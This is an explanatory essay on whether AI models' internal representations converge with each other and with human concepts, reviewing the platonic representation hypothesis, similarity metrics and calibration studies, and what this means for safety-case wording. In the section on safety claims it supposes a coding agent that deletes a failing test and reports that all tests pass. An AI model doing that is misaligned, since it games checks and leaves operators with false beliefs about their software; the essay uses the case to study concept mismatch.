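# Do AI models and humans share concepts? Converging representations as a basis for safety vocabulary

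## The argument from converging representations to shared safety words

People who assess the safety of AI systems use ordinary human words. They ask whether a model deceives its users, whether an action would cause harm, and whether anyone authorised it. These words stand for human concepts, but a model learns from data its own ways of sorting situations, which may not match the human concepts. One response starts from the finding that separately trained models tend to encode the same inputs in similar ways, and that the similarity appears to grow as models become more capable. If models also encode the world much as people do, human safety words may fit them well enough. That conclusion depends on several steps beyond the finding, and evidence for one step often doesn't support the next.

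### How a network encodes an input

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. A language model, for example, splits text into short pieces and looks up a list of numbers for each piece. Each layer combines these lists using its weights and passes new lists to the next layer, and the last layer predicts the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples to improve the predictions, but nobody chooses what the numbers passed between layers stand for.

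A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input at some layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^n$, which gives every input in a domain $\mathcal{X}$ a vector of $n$ numbers. An observer can learn little from any single number, so researchers compare networks by which inputs each one represents similarly. The paper measures this similarity with a kernel, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

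A toy network with $n = 2$ might encode a photograph of a dog as (0.9, 0.1), a wolf as (0.8, 0.3) and a teapot as (0.1, 0.9). The kernel score is 0.75 for dog and wolf, but only 0.18 for dog and teapot. Another network might produce the same numbers in reverse order, so that the dog is (0.1, 0.9). The entries differ between the two networks, but every kernel score is the same. When researchers say that two networks represent the world alike, they usually mean that the same things end up near each other in both, which is a matter of degree.

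### Concepts, extensions and ontologies

"Concept" is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main views: concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about cats. This view makes it easier to compare people with machines because it doesn't depend on what their internal machinery is made of. Here, a concept is similarly a way of grouping cases that a person or a model uses to predict or decide. Its extension is the set of all cases that fall under it, seen and unseen, so the extension of "dog" includes dogs not yet born.

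An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. Computer scientists also use the word more narrowly, for a formal description of one domain. According to *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these descriptions tend in practice to be tailored to their application. So two ontologies of the same subject can differ without either being wrong.

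Human concepts are not sharply defined either. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts how psychologists first looked for definitions and instead found a mixture of typical properties, remembered examples, and small theories about causes. People draw on different parts of this mixture on different occasions. The human concept of deception is therefore unlikely to be a simple rule that one could look for inside a network.

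### What a safety claim asks of a word

A safety claim is a statement about how a system behaves or works that somebody asks an assessor to accept. Developers already think in these terms. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives "the model deceiving its operator" as an example of a negative impact to mitigate.

Such claims are used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. The objective in their illustrative sketch requires the developer to show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below $10^{-7}$. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective is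 met, and assessors presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

Safety cases made their formal debut in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI developers took them up more recently. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, a September 2026 article in the Indian Express, quotes the company as treating safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI, lists them among the processes the company has introduced. Feakins and colleagues complain that some AI safety cases leave out the argument. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence supports it.

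For a claim about deception, the missing argument would have to address concepts. One such claim is that an agent that writes software and reports on its work "does not deceive its operators". To the assessor, deception roughly includes both false statements meant to mislead and true statements chosen to leave a false impression. But if training penalised the agent whenever a report contradicted the log of its actions, the network might have learned the category "reports that contradict the log" instead. The two categories could match on all of a thousand test cases, and the agent would pass. It might later delete a failing test and report, correctly, that every test in the suite passes. That report would be consistent with the log, but the assessor would call it deception because it leaves the operators with a false belief about their software.

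A sceptic might reply that the claim is in the assessor's words, so its truth depends on the assessor's concept and not on anything inside the network. That seems right, but the assessor still needs a way to know whether the claim is true. Tests cover a finite number of cases and the claim covers all of them, so an assessor who extrapolates is assuming that the system's behaviour changes at the boundary of the human concept. An instruction such as "do not deceive" relies on the same assumption, because the system will follow it according to whatever grouping the word became attached to in training. So does any tool meant to detect deception from a network's internal numbers.

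Mismatches of this kind have happened. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. The paper relates such cases to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and all of these fit whatever evidence the linguist gathers. Mistaking "rabbit" for "undetached rabbit part" need never lead anybody into the wrong action, because the two are always found together. The snow case is more worrying for an assessor because wolves also appear on grass, where the classifier could miss them.

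People repair many of these differences through conversation. *Alignment Games* (2026) observes that when people work with generative AI, the system's interpretation of a word typically stays implicit. A user who asks for a "less childish" poster may get new colours when the problem was the typography. The user can see the poster and ask again, but an assessor cannot count on being able to do this for a situation that has not yet arisen. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that errors also arise when systems infer what people want from their actions rather than their words. Such a system can get people's values systematically wrong if it neglects differences in concepts.

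### The five premises

Converging representations would be good news here. If models and people carve up situations in nearly the same way, the bet behind extrapolation is a safe one. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Capable models come to represent things alike.
2. What models share with each other they also share with humans.
3. The shared part includes the concepts used in safety claims.
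4. The sharing persists when models surpass their assessors.
5. Agreement of that degree is enough for the wording of a safety claim to be meaningful and checkable.

Some research already relies on much of this chain of premises. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) is about supervising future systems too powerful for people to check unaided, and its method needs a translation from the model's ontology into the human one. The translation is linear, meaning that each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's numbers. The paper cites earlier work that found human concepts in this form. It then assumes a very capable model "and thus" an exact translation, an inference that depends on the first four premises or something close to them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject this expectation, which they call "automatic convergence", in *We Can't Understand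 AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the opposite premise, that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently at many levels, so that even concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on careful inspection.

Premise 1 concerns only networks, so researchers can test it without human subjects. They feed the same inputs to many models, compare which inputs each model represents as similar, and check whether more capable models agree more. The platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that such models are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, falls under this premise, as does the search for identical components in different networks. A raw similarity score is weak evidence unless it is compared with the score that mismatched data would produce.

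Premise 2 requires evidence about people. Networks could agree closely with one another and still differ from humans, because they have similar designs and overlapping training data, which covers far more of the internet than any person has read. The relevant evidence is how people group things and judge their similarity, and to some extent brain recordings. There is also a theoretical argument for the premise. If some groupings fit the world better than others, any good learner should find them, whatever it is made of.

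The third premise concerns a different subject matter. Much of the evidence on convergence comes from photographs and their captions, and a photograph rarely shows whether someone had permission. Deception depends on what people believe and intend, and authorisation depends on who is entitled to decide what. Huh and colleagues say that abstract concepts will need a more nuanced version of their hypothesis. Agreement about dogs and teapots is therefore only weak evidence of agreement about safety concepts. Better evidence would come from testing the safety words directly. Researchers could compare people's and models' verdicts on contested cases, or train probes (simple classifiers that read a concept off a network's activations) and test them on situations unlike the training examples. People also disagree with each other about these words, so the human concepts that models would need to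 match are themselves somewhat unclear.

Premise 4 is a forecast. The closest thing to evidence for it comes from systems that already exceed every human at something, such as board games. Hewitt and colleagues point to the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which surprised expert observers and whose underlying idea, they say, people have yet to understand. They expect superhuman machines to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, because by definition "we do not yet know how to do what we can't". This gives good reason to expect that very capable systems will have some concepts that people lack, but not that they will lose the concepts people have. A chess player who learns a new strategic idea still knows what check is. It remains open whether the familiar concepts will continue to guide a system's decisions once it has others to use.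 If models resemble people because both face the same world, the resemblance has some chance of lasting, but rather less if it comes from training on human text and human approval.

Measuring similarity cannot by itself establish premise 5, because the premise concerns what an assessor needs from a word. That need varies with the claim and with how much harm a wrong verdict would do. A mismatch in one case per thousand might be harmless in a claim about politeness but disastrous in a claim about sabotage, particularly if the system can determine which cases come up.

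### Three senses of "the same concept"

Sharing a concept can mean three different things. Two concepts can have the same extension, meaning they cover exactly the same cases. They can have the same similarity relations, meaning each is close to the same neighbouring concepts and far from the same distant ones. Or they can play the same role, meaning that when a case falls under either concept, it leads to the same decisions. Any one of these can hold without the other two, as an example with two mushroom gatherers, Anna and Ben, can show. Each has a group of mushrooms called "good".

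Suppose Anna eats the mushrooms she calls good, Ben boils the ones he calls good to dye wool, and by coincidence the edible species are exactly the ones that give a usable dye. Their concepts of a good mushroom cover the same mushrooms, in this wood and in any other, so the extensions match, but the concepts otherwise differ. Anna groups good mushrooms with berries and nuts and uses her concept to choose food, while Ben groups them with lichens and madder root and uses his to choose dyes.

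In another version of the story, Anna and Ben arrange the day's finds by likeness and produce the same layout. Both put the field mushroom beside the yellow stainer, a poisonous lookalike, and far from the woody brackets. They also agree about which groups resemble which. But Ben, who only wants mushrooms to photograph, calls the yellow stainer "good", and Anna doesn't. Their similarity relations are the same, but "good" has a different extension and role for each of them.

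Or suppose that both of them cook whatever they call good and throw the rest away, but Anna learned from her grandmother, who went by smell, and Ben learned from a book arranged by colour. They cook different species and would lay out the table differently. The word "good" has only its role in common between them, which is to mark what they will cook.

Philosophers have drawn related distinctions. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes "two-factor" theories, in which one component of a concept determines what it applies to in the world and another, internal component helps explain how the person thinks. An older example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, illustrates the same distinction. The names "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to one man, but a reader can know a good deal about Orwell without knowing that any of it is true of Blair.

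The distinction matters because the argument can start with one sense and end with another. The evidence for premise 1 is mostly about similarity relations, because kernels and the scores built on them measure only those. The claim that an agent does not deceive its operators is mainly about extension. The assessor needs the system to count the same cases as deception that humans do, especially in cases nobody has tested. A claim about workings, such as that the agent is not planning to deceive, also requires the concept to play the same role, because a network might encode deception in a way that looks thoroughly human but not use that encoding when it chooses what to do. Rane and colleagues argue that representations in general offer clues about a model's concepts but don't guarantee that it uses them as a human would. In the second mushroom story, Anna could find Ben's table identical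 to her own and still fall ill from eating the mushrooms in his basket.

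## The platonic representation hypothesis and its original evidence

The best-known case for premise 1, that capable models come to represent things alike, is a 2024 paper that Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" (types of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". It is a position paper, so their own experiments are one part of a longer argument that draws on a decade of earlier work.

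The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from the shadows it casts on a wall. In the hypothesis, the shadows are data. A photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, and a network trained only on images or only on text learns from just one kind. Huh and colleagues use "statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of how probable events in the world are, alone and in combination.

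The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way, which earlier researchers had described as an "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola add that this common representation reflects the world behind the data. The first claim could be true without the second, because networks could also agree if they had all picked up the same quirks of their training data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models converge towards a shared model of whatever structure generates their observations. For a language model, that structure would include people's writing habits as well as the things they write about.

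### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues first compute a kernel for each, which gives a similarity score for every pair of inputs. They then list each item's $k$ nearest neighbours, meaning the $k$ other items with the highest scores. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is the average share of those neighbours that the two networks have in common. If $S_f(i)$ and $S_g(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in networks $f$ and $g$, then over $N$ items

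$$\text{mKNN}(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_f(i)\cap S_g(i)|}{k}.$$

Two toy networks, A and B, each encode five items as arrows of length one in a plane, so a single angle describes each item. The kernel score of two items is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. With $k=2$, an item's nearest neighbours are the two items whose arrows make the smallest angles with its own.

| Item | Angle in A | Nearest two in A | Angle in B | Nearest two in B | Shared |
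|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10° | wolf, cat | 40° | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| wolf | 0° | dog, cat | 0° | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| cat | 25° | dog, wolf | 28° | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| car | 80° | truck, cat | 62° | truck, dog | 1 of 2 |
| truck | 90° | car, cat | 75° | car, dog | 1 of 2 |

The overlap is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7. This is high partly because each item has only four possible neighbours, so neighbours picked at random would score 0.5 on average. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, random picks would score about 0.01.

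The measure ignores the order of neighbours within the list, so wolf gets the maximum score even though its closest neighbour is dog in A and cat in B. It also ignores the distances to items outside the list. Huh and colleagues first tried a stricter measure, centred kernel alignment, which takes all pairs of items into account, and found only a very weak trend. They defend the switch by arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is a reasonable choice for safety words, since anyone who extends a word from a known case to a new one relies mostly on the cases nearest to it. But it means that the evidence is for local agreement, with much weaker support for agreement across the whole layout.

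### From vision models to captions

Some of the earlier evidence came from model stitching, in which researchers join the front layers of one trained network to the back layers of another through a small connecting layer. If the combined network still performs well, the two networks have compatible representations where they are joined. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi found that they could join a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and that the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

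Huh and colleagues tested whether more capable models have more similar representations. They ran 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of place images, through 78 vision models and computed the overlap between the models with $k=10$. They also counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could solve with only a simple linear classifier on top of its representation. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the overlap within each group. Overlap was higher among models that solved more tasks, while the weak models' representations differed from one another in various ways.

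This is decent evidence for a trend among vision models, but the pool of 78 was less varied than it might appear, since 60 were ResNets, an older convolutional design, trained with contrastive objectives (discussed below). Stronger models might also agree because they are better at learning the peculiarities of photographs. Agreement between a model trained only on images and one trained only on text would be harder to explain this way.

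The second experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision models encoded the pictures, language models encoded the captions, and Huh and colleagues measured how much each picture's ten nearest pictures overlapped with its caption's ten nearest captions. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and the researchers measured their skill by how well they predicted a sample of web text. Overlap rose roughly in a straight line with that skill, and it also rose with the competence of the vision models. CLIP, a vision model whose training also involves text, had the highest overlap, but this fell after further training on image classification.

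The overlap reached only 0.16 of a possible 1. On average, an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network included only one or two of its ten nearest in the other. That is far above the 0.01 expected from random picks, so the networks did share something. But if someone labelled one picture and each network extended the label to that picture's nearest neighbours, the two networks would mostly label different things. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They also compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the best score, which inflates the results. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes how much of the convergence remains after calibration.

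Alexei Efros, a Berkeley researcher who has advised three of the four MIT authors, objects to the choice of data. He points out in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that Wikipedia's images and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most data has features that do not carry over from one medium to another. He notes that people still visit art museums when they could read the catalogue. On his view, even the 0.16 comes from favourable data.

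Short captions may also have lowered the score. Huh and colleagues tested this on images with unusually long descriptions, which they had a language model shorten to various lengths. The longer the caption, the better its representation matched the image's.

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, extended the idea to video clips, each with ten one-sentence captions written by different people. Using all ten captions instead of one raised the overlap by about 60% on average, and the best combinations of captions and video frames came close to 0.4. These gains required no retraining, so a good part of the original shortfall came from limited test inputs. However, the curve that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at about 0.41 for the best video model, so richer descriptions alone probably would not close the gap.

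A smaller test in the same work bears directly on safety language. The researchers took simple clips of coloured circles from the existing Test of Time dataset, with captions such as "a red circle appears after a blue circle". Each caption had three closely related captions in the set, and many models reached near-perfect overlap with $k=3$, but the agreement broke down with smaller $k$. In the language models, the caption's nearest neighbour was the one with the colours swapped, which uses the same words but describes the opposite order of events. The caption with the same meaning, "a blue circle appears before a red circle", was no closer than one that contradicted it. Zhu and colleagues note that they took these features from shallower layers, so deeper ones may do better. Still, "the agent deleted the file after it got permission" and "the agent got permission after it deleted the file"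 also use the same words for opposite orders of events, and a near-perfect overlap score would not show whether a network distinguishes them.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes. One, the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that every task rules out some ways of encoding the inputs. Almost any encoding is enough to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones, but fewer also let a network name the objects and judge their distance. Networks trained on the same large set of tasks are therefore limited to the few encodings that work for all of them. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text counts as many tasks because the text may be about anything.

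Another cause is capacity. If a best representation exists, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks will learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. This explains convergence between networks with different training objectives only if those objectives have roughly the same optimum, which is much of what the hypothesis is supposed to establish.

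A large network can fit the same data in many more ways than a small one, so two large networks could find different complicated solutions. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argue that training favours simple fits and that this simplicity bias gets stronger with size, so larger networks end up in a smaller region of the possible solutions than small ones do.

All three are plausible, and the experiments don't separate them, because larger models have usually also trained on more data and perform better at most things. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge possible causes that are less favorable to their hypothesis. Researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and they build for the same few kinds of chip, so these choices may be narrowing the range of designs. Training on human-made data could also explain the convergence.

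### An idealised proof, and the assumption it needs

Huh and colleagues make a more exact argument about what networks converge to. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of discrete events $z_1, \dots, z_T$, which can be known only through observations such as pixels or words. Let $P_{\text{coor}}(x_a, x_b)$ be the probability that observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ occur together within some time window, and let $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ be their overall probabilities.

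A contrastive learner is a network trained to tell real pairs from fake ones. A real pair consists of two observations from the same window, and a fake pair of two observations drawn independently at random. The best score such a learner can give a pair is the logarithm of the odds that it is real. If a fraction $p$ of the training pairs are real, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p\,P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{(1-p)\,P(x_a)P(x_b)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)}}_{K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

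The term $K_{\text{PMI}}$ is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often and negative if less often. The last term, $c_X$, is the same for every pair. In common contrastive methods, the network's score is the inner product of two representations, which is the kernel. A perfectly trained network $f_X$ therefore has a kernel equal to the pointwise mutual information plus $c_X$. An exact match also requires the world to be "smooth" in a technical sense, a condition that Huh and colleagues call somewhat strict and expect to be able to relax.

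So far this only says that a network trained on images learns which images go together. The step from images to the world assumes that each event produces exactly one observation and that no two events produce the same one. The observation is then a relabelling of the event with nothing lost, so all the probabilities carry over and $K_{\text{PMI}}(x_a,x_b) = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a,z_b)$. The same holds for a network $f_Y$ trained on text, and hence

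$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)\rangle - c_X \;=\; K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a,z_b) \;=\; \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)\rangle - c_Y.$$

The image network and the text network have the same kernel, apart from a constant. Ranking neighbours by inner product would therefore give every item the same neighbours in both networks, and mKNN would be 1.

The assumption fails when two different events look the same. Suppose that in a small world 9% of events consist of someone riding off on a bicycle with the owner's permission, 1% of someone doing so without permission, and 1% of a police car arriving. The police turn up near permitted rides as often as chance predicts, which gives a pointwise mutual information of 0, and near unpermitted rides fifty times as often, which gives $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. Text that mentions permission distinguishes the two kinds of ride, but they look identical in photographs, so an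 image network treats them as a single observation, whose pointwise mutual information with the police car is $\log 5.9 \approx 1.8$. The text and image kernels therefore differ, and neither a bigger network nor more photographs would help unless the photographs showed something that distinguished the rides, such as bolt cutters.

Huh and colleagues say that their proof holds only for lossless views. They suggest a weaker version in which two representations align up to a cap, set by how much information the inputs share and by the capacity of each network. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*. They built artificial pairs of inputs, varied how much information was unique to each input, and found that the highest alignment any pair of networks reached fell as that amount grew. It also fell on the Wikipedia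 data when they deleted characters from the captions and replaced pixels with noise. Damaged inputs are only a rough substitute for information that one medium has and another lacks, so the artificial data is the cleaner test. In the artificial data, larger networks improved alignment mainly when each input had little unique information.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a different kind of proof, which relaxes another idealisation, that everything matches exactly. It treats a network's representation of its environment as a machine with hidden states that takes actions and returns probabilities of what will happen next. In general, two such machines can behave almost alike without their hidden states corresponding. But in a restricted class where the states are vectors, the smallest machines with nearly the same behaviour all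 map onto a common one, with an error that grows in proportion to the difference in behaviour. This makes convergence more robust to small errors, but the proof still assumes that the systems receive nearly the same observations, so it does not address the bicycle problem.

Huh and colleagues work through one real case, colour. They measured how often pixel colours occur near each other in a set of small images, expressed this as pointwise mutual information, and used it to arrange the colours in a three-dimensional layout. They made similar layouts from the way two language models encode 20 colour words. All of the layouts roughly resembled the standard chart of how people perceive colours. Text and images both contain plenty of information about colour.

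### Abstract words

The best counterexample to the hypothesis came from an anonymous reviewer, who pointed out that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues concede the point and add that language may be unable to describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse. Where images and text carry different information, networks with access to only one of them cannot arrive at the same representation.

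Most safety words are on the free-speech side of this divide, because they concern intentions and permissions. More generally, *Unveiling the Mystery of Visual Attributes of Concrete and Abstract Concepts* (2024) notes that abstract concepts often lack a distinctive visual component. Without one, there can be no agreement between image and text networks, which is the most persuasive kind of evidence because the two have little in common except the world their data describe. For "authorised", one language model would have to be compared with another. Language models learn from much the same text, so their agreement may come from the text.

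Language models may still represent authorisation in similar ways. Text is full of people giving permission, exceeding it and arguing about it afterwards, and a model that encodes who permitted what will predict such text better. The multitask argument applies to authorisation as much as to dogs, and the cap on image–text alignment doesn't apply to alignment between two text models. But this hasn't been tested. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports fine-grained agreement between vision and language models but doesn't settle whether concepts like "dog" align better than ones like "justice".

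In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) had 40 German speakers pick the odd one out in triplets drawn from 40 nouns, and compared the similarities implied by their choices with those in five language models. The two sets of similarities agreed moderately, but much of the agreement was due to concreteness, the extent to which a word relates to sensory experience. A model can group "justice" with abstract words and "table" with concrete ones, as people do, without relating "justice" to "permission" as people do. The study used few nouns and old, simple models (the newest design was GPT-2), so the result is little more than a reason to test abstract words separately.

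### Special-purpose systems and world models

The hypothesis is also limited in which systems it covers, because the argument from many tasks applies only to systems that must do well at many tasks. A program that keeps a car in its lane and one that predicts protein shapes may share very little, and either may do better with shortcuts that have no use elsewhere. Huh and colleagues add that robotics had not yet shown the convergence found in vision and language.

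Narrow systems that share a subject seem to converge to some extent. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that predicted the energy of materials better had representations closer to the best model's. Some models that read molecules as strings of text agreed more with models that take three-dimensional coordinates of atoms than language models agree with vision models. Training data mattered more than architecture.

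On structures far from their training data, though, nearly all the models collapsed onto a representation with little information. Their representations were more similar there than on familiar structures, according to measures that compare the whole layout. High similarity can therefore mean that the models have all lost the same distinctions. This is a concern for assessors who extrapolate to unfamiliar situations, because two models with very similar representations of a novel case may both be missing what matters in it.

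Researchers have since tested the hypothesis on world models, which are closer to robotics because they predict what a scene will look like after a given action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of the same design on top of different ready-made vision networks, in five simulated tasks that included steering through a maze and manipulating a rope. They used the predictor with the best overall planning record, built on the vision network DINOv2, as a fixed reference and tracked how similar the others became to it. Predictors built on two other transformer networks, SigLIP and MAE, grew more similar to the reference over the first ten rounds of training in most tasks. The similarity usually dropped when the predictor first transformed the vision network's output, then often recovered as the predictor learned, so it did not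 simply carry over from the vision networks. Further training did not raise the similarity steadily.

The representations of the ResNet-based predictor never approached the reference, even in the maze task, where it planned slightly better than three of the DINOv2 versions. The hypothesis is about capable models, and the maze result is evidence against dismissing this predictor as too weak to count, although it was the worst planner in the other four tasks. The evidence is thin because so few designs were compared, but it suggests that architecture can keep the representations of competent models from converging, at least at this scale.

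Li and colleagues also tested whether predictors with similar layouts were interchangeable by joining the first three layers of one to the last three of another. A DINOv2 predictor joined to a SigLIP one in this way reached the goal in 90% of maze trials and 62% of trials in a task called Wall. With MAE's layers first and DINOv2's last, the success rate was 74% in the maze but only 2% in Wall, even though the MAE predictor's layout had come to resemble the others in Wall too. The researchers attributed the failure to MAE's weaker planning in that task, since the small layer connecting the two halves cannot supply information that the first half never encoded.

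## What remains after the similarity scores are corrected

Huh and colleagues found an overlap of 0.16 between pictures and captions, and it rose with the skill of the language model. Both findings rest on raw scores, which include whatever similarity the measuring procedure would find between networks that have nothing in common. In 2026 several groups tried to remove that part of the score. Most reused the original 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and many of the original models, but they came to different conclusions about what converges.

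### How unrelated networks come to look alike

Larger networks can score higher on similarity without being more alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić trace this to width and depth. Width is the number $d$ of entries in a representation. It matters for measures that use all pairs of items, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Huh and colleagues had set aside in favour of mKNN. CKA starts from a table of kernel scores for each network, with a row and a column for each of the $n$ items. After centring the tables so that every row and column averages zero, one computes

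$$\text{CKA}(K_A,K_B)=\frac{\langle K_A,K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}.$$

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator makes two identical tables score 1.

Suppose both networks produce only noise. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so an item's score with any other item is close to zero, while its score with itself stays high. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and very small ones elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises the CKA score. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance score is of the order of $d/n$. For Gaussian noise it is about $d/(n+d)$, so two unrelated networks with 1,024 entries per vector ($d$) would score about 0.5 on 1,024 items ($n$). In the Wikipedia experiment, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. Real representations have more structure than noise, so their chance scores are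 lower, but the necessary correction still grew with width among vision models compared on the same pictures.

Depth matters because Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 384 pairs, and comparing it with a 60-layer one gives 720. The best of 720 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 384. This increase is slow, growing no faster than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons, but deeper networks are usually wider too, and width has already inflated the scores from which the maximum is taken.

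### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a single procedure, which works for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score $s$ for the true pairing of pictures and captions. If the score is a maximum over layers, take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole calculation, including the maximum.
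3. Do this a few hundred times to find out what scores arise by chance.
4. Set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of these chance scores exceed.
5. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below the threshold.

Shuffling breaks the link between a picture and its caption but does not change either network's width, depth or internal layout. After correction, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1.

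For mKNN, the chance level doesn't depend on width. After a shuffle, each of an item's $k$ neighbours in one network has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is also $k/(n-1)$. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, this is 10/999, or about 0.01. Even a threshold of 0.02 would only reduce the observed 0.16 to 0.14, so nearly all of the modest overlap remains after calibration.

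Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's skill from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which fits one set of representations onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both global and local measures, so the networks' overall layouts do have something in common, but calibration removed most of the evidence that these layouts become more alike as the networks improve.

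mKNN compares which items are neighbours in two networks, and these can match even when the distances differ. In one network, the distances from "dog" to "wolf", "cat" and "teapot" might be 1, 2 and 9, and in another 3, 4 and 5. The two nearest neighbours are the same, but "teapot" is an outlier only in the first network. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items, they found no alignment after calibration. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, which holds that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

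### What happens with more pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are about the closest 1%, and even the nearest may not be very near. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement survives when better neighbours are available. Alexei Efros, who had objected to the Wikipedia data, is a co-author. The team kept the 1,024 original items as queries and enlarged the pool of candidates to one million and then to 15 million. Overlap at $k=10$ between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model with three billion parameters fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

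At 15 million candidates the chance level is below one in a million, so an overlap of 0.008 is still well above chance. But fewer than one neighbour in a hundred is shared, and most of the surviving matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to filter out. Pairs of networks that both took images, or both took text, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same enlarged pools, so a bigger pool doesn't destroy agreement in general. Koepke and colleagues use a photograph of a car to show how a vision model and a language model can have different but sensible neighbours. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest picture may show a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption describes the same model of car from any angle.

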